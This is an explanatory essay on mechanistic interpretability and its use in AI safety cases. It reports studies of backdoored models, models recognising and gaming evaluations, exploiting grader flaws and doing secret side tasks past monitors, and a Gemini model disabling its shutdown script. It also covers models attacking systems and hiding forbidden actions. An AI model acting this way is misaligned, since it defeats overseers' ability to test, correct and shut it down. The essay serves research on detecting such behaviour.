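To audit fine-tuned models, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They used models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. Some had backdoors, behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Others had learned to misbehave broadly from narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, in some cases from the weights alone. It also suggested that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions, which would explain why descriptions of the original model remain useful. The comparison requires access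 to the original model.

Neurons also helped explain a failure of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seemed to work through a mechanism like a backdoor. A test that only asks the model questions could miss this, since the model may fail to answer whether the knowledge is hidden or gone.

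### Describing neurons and understanding a network

Reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from celebration to irritation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

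Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It employs Cammarata, Tigges and their co-authors, and its business depends on people believing that neural networks can be understood. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want tests from outside the company. Results from Shone and Dunlap and from Transluce provide some support, though neither group tested the 90% figure.

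Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Each neuron in Qwen3-8B has 12,288 weights, with 4,096 each for the gate, value and output. A description such as "fires on Colorado" can be accurate but leave out nearly everything those weights specify, including how the neuron combines its inputs and what it does when they conflict.

Even complete descriptions of the neurons might not identify the network's algorithm. In Méloux and colleagues' XOR network, every neuron can be interpreted as a simple logic gate, yet tens of thousands of interpretations fitted the network as a whole. Similarly, knowing what each variable in a program stands for makes the program much easier to follow, but the reader still has to work out what the program does.

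Cammarata's team has started on this with agents that examined as many as 100,000 attribution graphs, according to DeepTech深科技. Much of a transformer's computation also happens outside the neurons. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens matter, and the residual stream holds curves and other shapes that no single neuron represents. Goodfire's own technical chief, Dan Balsam, expects no one tool to be enough. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he says MLP layers are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need a different method for the residual stream and to analyze attention by decomposing its weights.

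## What led researchers to change their assumptions

Between 2020 and 2026, researchers revised or reopened all five of their starting assumptions. The table also covers two claims that depend on them: that sparse autoencoders recover a network's own features, and that circuits explain what a network computes.

| Assumption | When and how researchers stated it | First strong evidence against it | Revised form | Standing in December 2026 |
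|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons have single meanings | 2020, in *Zoom In*, for the typical neuron | 2017, a neuron that fires on cats and cars | Learned directions are the units (2023), or neurons have one main function with related offshoots (2026) | Reopened |
| The stream's coordinates are arbitrary | 2021, from the architecture | 2023, extreme values along a few coordinates | The architecture favours no axis, but training can | Settled in the revised form |
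| Networks use superposition | 2020, to explain mixed neurons; 2022, in toy models | 2026, a new reading of the car-and-dog circuit | Probable in the stream, doubtful among MLP neurons | Disputed |
| Features are directions | 2020, as a speculative claim | 2024, weekdays and months on circles | Features can have several dimensions but combine by addition | False as a rule for every feature, still in daily use |
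| Different networks learn the same features | 2020, from a few image classifiers | 2023, small networks that differed only in their seed | Networks draw on a shared stock of solutions | Partly true |
| Latents are the network's own features | 2023, as a conjecture | 2024–2025, gaps in latents and disagreement between seeds | A dictionary is one useful description among several | Doubtful for single latents |
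| Circuits explain the computation | 2020, from curve detectors | 2025, many circuits that fit equally well | A circuit is one sufficient account of a behaviour | Open |

### What changed researchers' minds

Some of this evidence is older than the assumption it counts against. *Feature Visualization* had shown the cat-and-car neuron three years before *Zoom In*, and in 2015 Li and colleagues had found features that appeared in only one of four copies of a network. Much of the field gave up on neurons only around 2023, when Bricken and colleagues offered an alternative. This fits the historian Thomas Kuhn's argument that scientists seldom drop a theory because of anomalies alone and usually wait for a rival.

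Sparse autoencoders gave researchers an alternative to studying neurons, but newer tools have since brought some of them back. AI agents can run far more experiments on neurons than a person could, and neurons now look more readable. It is hard to tell how much of each shift reflects the networks themselves and how much reflects what the latest tool describes well. The return to neurons therefore needs the same tests that researchers eventually applied to the dictionaries of features learned by sparse autoencoders.

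Counterexamples most undermined assumptions that implied exact predictions, such as the assumption about the residual stream's coordinates. In that case, the clue came from work on compressing models rather than from interpretability.

Toy models led much of the field to treat superposition as settled, despite Elhage and colleagues' caveats. Experiments on small networks weakened the case for universality, because even copies of the same network learned different features when trained on the same task.

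When simple baselines outperformed their methods, researchers changed what they worked on more than what they believed. A latent may still represent a real feature even if a linear probe outperforms it, but it is hard to justify spending another year on a method that performs worse than taking the difference between two averages.

Re-examining famous examples strengthened the evidence for some assumptions and weakened it for others. The Othello model had seemed to be a counterexample to linear features, but relabelling the board as "mine" and "yours" turned it into evidence for them. Cammarata re-examined the car-and-dog circuit, an influential example of superposition in a real network, and it no longer held up as one.

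### Predictions, defeats and new definitions

Several revisions surprised few people, since Olah and colleagues had already called their evidence for universality anecdotal, and *Feature Visualization* had suggested in 2017 that neurons might be the wrong units of analysis.

Researchers made other revisions because a specific prediction had failed. The clearest case concerns the coordinates of the residual stream, and another concerns sparse autoencoders. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recall in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoder latents with ordinary probes on unfamiliar data and found the opposite of what it had predicted.

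In the remaining cases, researchers kept a claim by redefining one of its terms. Olah kept the claim that features are linear by no longer requiring each feature to be one-dimensional. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and treats related responses as one function, so many more neurons qualify as having a single function. Two networks that add numbers by different steps can share an "algorithm" if their steps are described abstractly enough.

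A new definition is reasonable if it still rules something out. Olah's does, because some small recurrent networks violate it. Researchers can check Cammarata's account by watching neurons develop during training. The newer claim that "mechanisms" are the basic units rules out less so far. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, and describes the field as largely qualitative, with core assumptions that are often implicit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends working with philosophers to clarify such concepts.

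### A small field with its own outlets

Olah co-wrote the papers that stated all five original assumptions, as well as two of the main revisions. After several researchers from the Distill series moved to Anthropic, they published on their own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Many other researchers posted their work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The interviewer Robert Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

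*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of two communities that study the inner workings of language models. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. The approach was new in computer vision, but when the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying neurons, attention patterns and probes for years, and had held their own workshop since 2018.

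The newcomers largely worked apart from NLP researchers. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the language-model reading lists in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start with work from 2021 or 2022. The word "mechanistic" now has four meanings, one of which is simply that a paper's author belongs to this community. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that NLP researchers accused the newcomers of rediscovering existing methods, and that the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight.

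Mechanistic interpretability's separation from NLP research probably delayed some corrections. By 2018, NLP researchers had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and by 2019 they were proposing better baselines. Bricken and colleagues tested their autoencoder on a model with shuffled weights in 2023, but Heap and colleagues' larger comparison with random networks didn't appear until 2025. Saphra and Wiegreffe also see researchers repeating older arguments, such as whether a correlation between a neuron and a concept shows that the model uses the neuron.

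### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan covers so many spots that some will match the photographs by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained version of BERT with random weights. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold, and a simple probe also did better than chance. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that a correction would remove the weak correlations. Results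 that clearly beat chance but are no better than a random network's are a harder problem.

They separate four problems:

- Results vary with the seed, the dataset or the settings.
- Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The experiment measures something other than what the claim is about. For instance, a probe can read a concept from the activations, and the researcher concludes that the network uses it.

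Méloux and colleagues consider the third problem the deepest, because researchers can't use more precise measurements of the same kind to choose between explanations that fit equally well. They suggest restricting the candidate explanations when a method only predicts activations. When a method intervenes on the network, they suggest more targeted interventions, since the network may have several routes to the same answer.

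They also want researchers to repeat each analysis on something that lacks the supposed mechanism, such as a network with random weights, randomly rotated activations or data with shuffled labels. This can take little computation. If a trained network were no different from 20 random versions, it would have a 1/21 chance, just under 5%, of producing the best result.

Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as random baselines, were statistical and that each part of the field had to discover them for itself. This is their answer to researchers who may expect better methods to fix the failures one at a time.

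Comparisons with random networks would have exposed the weakness of automated scores for latents much earlier. They probably wouldn't have caught the mistake that Cammarata now sees in the car-and-dog circuit, because training did produce that circuit and the dispute is over what its neurons detect. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their demands, and *Zoom In* labelled its claims speculative. Publishing the example was therefore less of a mistake than relying on it so heavily for six years.

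### Correcting mistakes in public

Informal publication also lets researchers correct claims quickly and share minor results. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah corrected the claim about the stream's coordinates less than two years after Elhage and Olah helped make it. Olah restated the linear hypothesis within months of seeing the weekday circles. In its *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic shares minor results that are unlikely to become papers, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

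Forums let researchers debate findings without waiting months for a journal to print the exchange. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) warned that many people outside the field didn't realise how badly a leading sparse autoencoder's reconstructions damage a language model's predictions. He estimated that the damage was equivalent to losing at least nine tenths of the model's training compute. Leo Gao, who was building such autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed. Nanda replied that converting the damage into compute was difficult, and that researchers didn't know how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality.

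When Google DeepMind's team announced its change of strategy, a long-standing critic of the field thanked Nanda on the Alignment Forum, adding, "Most people pivot quietly." The same critic blamed "genius worship" of Olah for the approach's long dominance and called the outcome foreseeable. The record partly supports both remarks. Corrections came quickly when the original researchers looked for mistakes. But InceptionV1 was available to everyone, and the best-known correction to its car-and-dog circuit still came from one of the circuit's discoverers.

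### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. They would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with "proxy tasks", which are concrete tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

Part of their reason was disappointment with progress, their own included. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to get better reconstructions from fewer active latents. Nanda and colleagues now say that they learned little from the first six months, because nobody knew how small the error had to be or what a smaller one would allow them to do. They list other obstacles too:

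- Features can be in superposition across several layers.
- Modern models write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes the computation much more complicated than a single prediction.
- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the part did.

The other reason was that models had become more interesting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues note that the subtracted vector might itself have encouraged misbehaviour, but they think this is unlikely. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda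 said that the ambitious work had been useless for this problem.

Some problems didn't require looking inside the model at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction came first, and said in the prompt that shutdown took priority. It then always complied. (Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally still resisted.)

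One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and members of their team disagree about how much of it to do. They think the field already does plenty of it because researchers enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects instead that competing with simpler methods on practical tasks favors work that wins on those tasks, whether or not it produces understanding.

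### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic kept to the ambitious goal for longer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared it to building a highly precise MRI scanner for AI models. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team had shifted its focus over the previous year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

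Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but writes more about what models now do. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Models are also getting harder to monitor from their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens one argument for Google DeepMind's approach, because the simple method that had worked so well on Gemini was reading its written reasoning.

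Anthropic has had more success with tools that don't list a model's parts. It describes training Claude to translate its own internal activity into ordinary language, a method it calls natural language autoencoders. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a reader can't trace an explanation to the part of an activation that led to it, and that the translator may invent thoughts the model never had.

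Both changes of strategy still rely on the older assumptions. Subtracting a vector to stop a model from recognising tests works only if that vector affects the intended concept without changing too much else. But this doesn't require every feature to be a direction, so the newer work needs only a much weaker form of the hypothesis.

### Those who still want full understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Gao (2025) defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and understanding its mechanism to using a proper debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions you didn't know you were making. Gao also argues that future AI may differ greatly from today's models, and that someone who knows *why* a safety method works has a better chance of seeing when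 it will stop working.

Gao compares older and newer circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers traced GPT-2's ability to pick the right name in sentences about Mary and John to a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained over 1,500 channels, and the MLP layers were still unexplained. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so in new models that it had trained to have few connections, which Gao admits makes the comparison harder. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of, which Gao takes to mean that these tests leave plenty of room to measure further progress.

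A sceptic replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Answering one question at a time wouldn't help, the sceptic argued, because being certain of any answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. The sceptic still wanted the work to continue as one approach among several, a view Nanda and colleagues share. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time.

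Partial understanding has already been useful to people who build models. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Their discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Gao hopes for much more, starting with a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, but accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

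## How far a safety case can rely on these assumptions

A developer deciding whether to release a powerful model has less room for error than a researcher, because a wrong assumption may go unnoticed until the model has done harm.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries use safety cases. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer typically prepares the case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to decide. Under the standard definition, which appears in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a case covers one application in one operating environment. A case for a chatbot therefore doesn't cover the same model running a company's servers.

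A safety case often consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company claims that its reviewers would catch any backdoor its coding model tried to insert into its software. As evidence, engineers plant 200 backdoors themselves, and the reviewers catch 190. The argument linking this result to the claim assumes that the model's backdoors would be no harder to spot than the engineers'. If that assumption is false, the claim can be false even though the count is correct. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, however well a developer structures the case.

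The field's assumptions about features are part of the argument in a safety case based on interpretability, because they connect a measurement, such as a latent that stays at zero, to a claim about what the model will do.

### A safety case built on features

Grosse (2024), in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, outlined what such a case might look like. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could cause catastrophes through misuse or by acting on their own. One sketch allows that the model may be hostile and relies on restrictions and monitors to catch it. Another asks whether training rewards deception. The interpretability sketch has four main parts:

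1. Researchers train sparse autoencoders or something similar, and pick out features "of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan.
2. They monitor these features while people use the model. If the features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
3. They steer the model's features to test whether it behaves differently when it takes its situation to be a test.
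4. One team deliberately trains misaligned models, called model organisms, and another tries to catch them with the same tools.

The central claim is that the model can't sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without setting off the monitor. For that to be true, a lot has to hold:

- The model represents harmful intent as a feature that the autoencoder can learn.
- The dictionary contains a latent for it, even though examples are rare in ordinary use.
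- The latent fires in every case, unlike the "starts with S" latent that stayed silent on "short".
- Every kind of sabotage involves this latent or another one on the list.
- The latent works in deployment as it did in the model organisms.
- The model can't keep the latent quiet while it carries out a plan.
- The latent almost never fires on harmless conversations.

The second requirement is hard to meet. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that autoencoders generally learn only features that occur in their training data, but a feature of high concern should hardly ever occur. Researchers could look for it in the base model, before safety training, or in transcripts of harmful behaviour from elsewhere. For a less extreme feature, such as deception, they could use harmless cases, like a model playing a shady car salesman. They would then have to hope that the same latent fires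 when the model vouches for code that contains a backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to make such transfer likely, but not enough to be highly confident. In a reply, the team behind the sketch conceded that finding these features is an open problem. They suggested combining several features, for example by raising an alarm only if "harmful plan" is active and "fictional character" is not.

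Readers on LessWrong raised further doubts. The sketch relies on experiments in which a model organism stops misbehaving when researchers switch off a feature. One reader replied to Grosse that this shows the feature contributes to one model's sabotage, but not that all sabotage requires it. Another worried that the sketch used only three model organisms. A method that catches half of all misaligned models would pass three independent tests one time in eight. A more favourable reader would be over 80% confident in a feature if researchers found it without much searching and it proved necessary across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms. However, this reader doubted that researchers would find such a feature.

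Some of the requirements can be tested now. One reader suggested asking Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge latent as inactive as possible, and checking whether larger models are better at it. The false alarm rate can also be measured, and it must be very low. A monitor that wrongly fires on one conversation in a million would raise about ten false alarms in ten million conversations, which would force the developer to withdraw a harmless model.

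Grosse presented the sketches as hypothetical examples, and wrote that none of them fully succeeds in addressing the risk of sabotage.

### Steering models away from recognising tests

In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report that it described as roughly a complete case about the risk of misalignment from its current models. The company knew of no similar document from another leading developer. Bowman (2025) wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the 60-page report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Later reports use interpretability much more modestly than Grosse's sketch would.

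One use is to make safety tests more informative. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Nanda cited in favour of simple methods, subtracting a single vector brought out misaligned behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed. Anthropic ran most of its important evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 both with and without steering vectors, which it drew from several sources.

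Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports the same kind of experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Suppressing the model's representations of being in a test modestly increased its cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

Small changes in behaviour under steering are harder to interpret than large ones. If steering brings out bad behaviour, the model is capable of it under some conditions. If steering changes nothing, the model may be well behaved, or the steering vector may have removed only part of what the model uses to recognise a test. Anthropic acknowledged having no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal misalignment that appears only in realistic situations. It also hadn't used steering in its most realistic tests. To look for this kind of misalignment, it relied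 mainly on records of employees using the model for real work.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's auditors also use natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives one activation vector *h* and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to reproduce the vector. Training minimises the squared error

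‖*h* − *h*′‖²

where *h*′ is the reconstruction. The text does the job that a list of active latents does in a sparse autoencoder.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written. In early experiments without this step, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled them and translated them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

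The method proved useful in the audit of Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data for a cause, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers had not.

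In another test, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and the researchers used an attribution graph to confirm that it attended more to its own answer than to the tool's. In both cases, the researchers took a hypothesis from the text and confirmed it by other means.

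Researchers can also edit an explanation and steer the model with the difference between the vectors reconstructed from the original and edited versions. In a toy test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanations and steered with the resulting difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

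To measure whether the model recognised tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations at 50 random points in each response. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 described the situation as a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, gives the figure for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, as 26%. The measure flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model or made the prompts more realistic.

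It also missed some awareness that the model had put in writing. In a scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 expressed suspicion of a test more often than the explanations indicated. The 50 points often fell outside the relevant passage, and even explanations for words right next to it showed no sign of suspicion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the audit of the model with a hidden objective, using AI agents as the investigators. Agents with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data could discover that the model was exploiting known flaws in its grading system. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text didn't reliably help. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The choice of layer also mattered, since the output of a natural language autoencoder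 for a later layer mentioned the habits but not the grading system.

The explanations contain many false claims, and further training didn't make these rarer. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than details, or when they recur at several points in the text. But the researchers could check only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about the model's internal reasoning. The model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

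Developers create a further risk if they train on the results. Dubach worries that rewarding a model for harmless-looking explanations would teach it to satisfy the reader. As a similar precaution for sparse autoencoders, Grosse had proposed not training on any feature that a safety case needs.

### What risk reports conclude from internal evidence

Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating Opus 4.6 before its release. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged it "likely, though not certain" that they would have caught misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not think they were likely to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts they hadn't studied.

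Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment from context-dependent misalignment. Coherent misalignment is more dangerous, because the model can act on any good opportunity, but it is also easier to find. If one input in 100 triggers misaligned reasoning, a random sample of 1,000 inputs will almost certainly include some that do. If only one in a million does, the chance that the sample includes any is about 0.1%.

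Audits can miss problems that were deliberately planted in a model. In an exercise for the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had used the same memory file over several sessions. The auditors didn't detect the problem, although separate monitoring of the model's actions did. Anthropic counts its earlier exercises as successes, but in one of them an automated audit missed three of ten planted quirks.

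The reports depend mainly on other kinds of evidence, including evidence about what the model cannot do. When researchers told Opus 4.6 to complete a secret side task while a monitor read its reasoning, it succeeded only 18% of the time. Anthropic also argued that the model couldn't do sophisticated step-by-step planning without writing it down. Neither argument requires a theory of features, but both get weaker as models improve. Mythos Preview sometimes completed such side tasks undetected even while writing long chains of reasoning. Anthropic had not seen this in any earlier model, though the success rate was still low.

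METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a version of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A commentary on that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), stresses that monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all work on sensitive computing clusters, so the safety case has gaps outside interpretability as well. Anthropic also doesn't yet treat its interpretability-based monitors as a primary defence.

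### Amodei's hope and Nanda's doubt

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei argued that recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track towards an MRI for AI, with "a real chance of success". His main worry was speed, because AI was ahead of interpretability and advancing very quickly.

One simple argument for this kind of optimism is that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda once believed this argument, but explained the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* why it no longer seemed convincing. Nanda wrote that people who make the argument take the flaws of behavioural tests seriously but assume that interpretability has no equally deep flaws. Superposition and the errors in existing tools limit what researchers can conclude, even if the model is not trying to hide anything.

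Nanda's target was high reliability, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, for AI far more capable than people. Neither interpretability nor behavioural testing seemed likely to reach that target. One obstacle is that researchers who find no circuit for deception may have missed one, and it is unclear whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule one out.

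One reader proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid this problem by running only the part they understood, which would leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they address. A third added that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can include things nobody has understood, for instance through the exact strengths of its latents. The proposal therefore needs a much stricter test of understanding than reconstruction error. If researchers could understand a model that well, the proposal would be a good solution, because it would make the model safe without a search for every possible danger.

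Nanda still wanted interpretability as part of a portfolio, because it can fail in different ways from behavioural tests. Linear probes also belong in that portfolio. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about becoming "a big convert" to them because they are simple and they work. Nanda's pessimistic forecast did not cover what large numbers of AI researchers could achieve, which Nanda didn't feel able to predict. That exception matters more now that AI agents examine neurons and attribution graphs in bulk.

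Amodei and Nanda could both be right. Interpretability may become good enough to catch many misaligned models but not to certify that a model has no hidden objective.

### Finding something and ruling it out

Evidence from inside a model can more easily show that something is present than that it is absent. Similarly, a surveyor can show that a building contains asbestos with one confirmed sample, but showing that it contains none requires checking every material with a test that works on all of them.

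| Evidence | What "we found X" needs | What "X is absent" also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A test that the model uses what the probe reads | X lies along a straight direction, and the probe works on unfamiliar inputs |
| Steering test | A push of realistic size that has more effect than random ones | The vector captures every way the model represents X |
| Dictionary search | A latent with the right label and the expected effects | The dictionary is complete, and no other latent has absorbed part of X |
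| Circuit | Edits that change the behaviour as predicted | No other circuit produces X, even on inputs nobody has tried |
| Text readout | Confirmation by another method | X is present at the layer and tokens examined, and the model can put it into words |

A causal test can support the middle column almost on its own. When researchers replaced Texas with California inside Claude and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, they had good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. That evidence will still hold even if researchers later decide that the Texas latents were several features, or part of a curve. Likewise, the faulty training data behind the Russian answers exists regardless of what the explanations were really describing.

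To rule out X in general, researchers need a complete and correct decomposition of the network, because X could be in any part they left out or misread. They don't have one, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists the weak theoretical foundations of current decomposition methods among the field's open problems. Narrower claims are easier to support. Anthropic's claim about goals that are active in most contexts needs only enough samples and a tool that usually works, because the tool would have many chances to detect such goals. UK AISI also raises the possibility of using interpretability only to detect misalignment.

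Of the field's founding assumptions, linearity matters most to a safety case, because linear probes, most steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all depend on it in some form. Universality matters when researchers validate a tool on model organisms and then use it on a different model. Superposition makes false alarms more likely, since one feature can produce a false reading on another's direction. Whether the residual stream has special coordinates hardly matters unless someone wants to read the coordinates one at a time.

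Natural language autoencoders don't assume linearity, so they can in principle catch things that linear tools miss. But the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model being investigated, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' only reason to expect honest reports from it is that its training rewards accurate reconstruction.

### An illustration with two detectors

An example with invented numbers shows how much a doubtful assumption can weaken a safety case. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a detector for hidden objectives relies on an assumption about features. The detector never gives a false alarm. It catches 90% of hidden objectives if the assumption holds but only 20% if it doesn't, and researchers are 80% confident that the assumption holds.

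In a hypothetical set of 10,000 such models, 500 have a hidden objective. The assumption holds for 400 of the 500, and the detector misses 40 of these. It fails for the other 100, and the detector misses 80. That leaves 120 hidden objectives among the 9,620 models with a clean scan, or about 1.2%. If the assumption were certain to hold, the detector would miss only 50, and the share would be about 0.5%.

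Suppose the developer adds a second detector that is just as good but relies on the same assumption. It misses 4 of the 40 and 64 of the 80, which leaves 68 undetected, or about 0.7%. Someone who treated the two detectors as independent would expect only 29 of the 500 to go undetected, because each detector misses 24% of hidden objectives overall, and 24% of 24% is about 6%.

| Evidence | Remaining chance of a hidden objective |
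|---|---|
| No scan | 5% |
| One clean scan | 1.2% |
| One clean scan, if the assumption were certain | 0.5% |
| Two clean scans that share the assumption | 0.7% |
| Two clean scans, wrongly treated as independent | 0.3% |
| One clean scan and a weaker test that doesn't need the assumption | 0.6% |

The test in the last row catches only half of hidden objectives, but it does so whether or not the assumption holds. It reduces the 120 misses to 60, so it helps slightly more than a second detector with a 90% catch rate. This is a good reason to want the portfolio that Nanda describes.

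The calculation still favors the second detector, because it treats the two detectors' misses as independent when the assumption fails. If both miss the same models, the second finds none of the 80, and the remaining risk is about 0.9%. Adding more detectors of this kind would never reduce the risk below 0.8%.

Real audits use evidence that is only partly independent. In its update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent", and employees' experience with a model, for example, doesn't depend on how features work. A probe, a steering vector and a sparse autoencoder from the same layer have much more in common, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between three independent sources.

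### Whether past revisions are a reason for doubt

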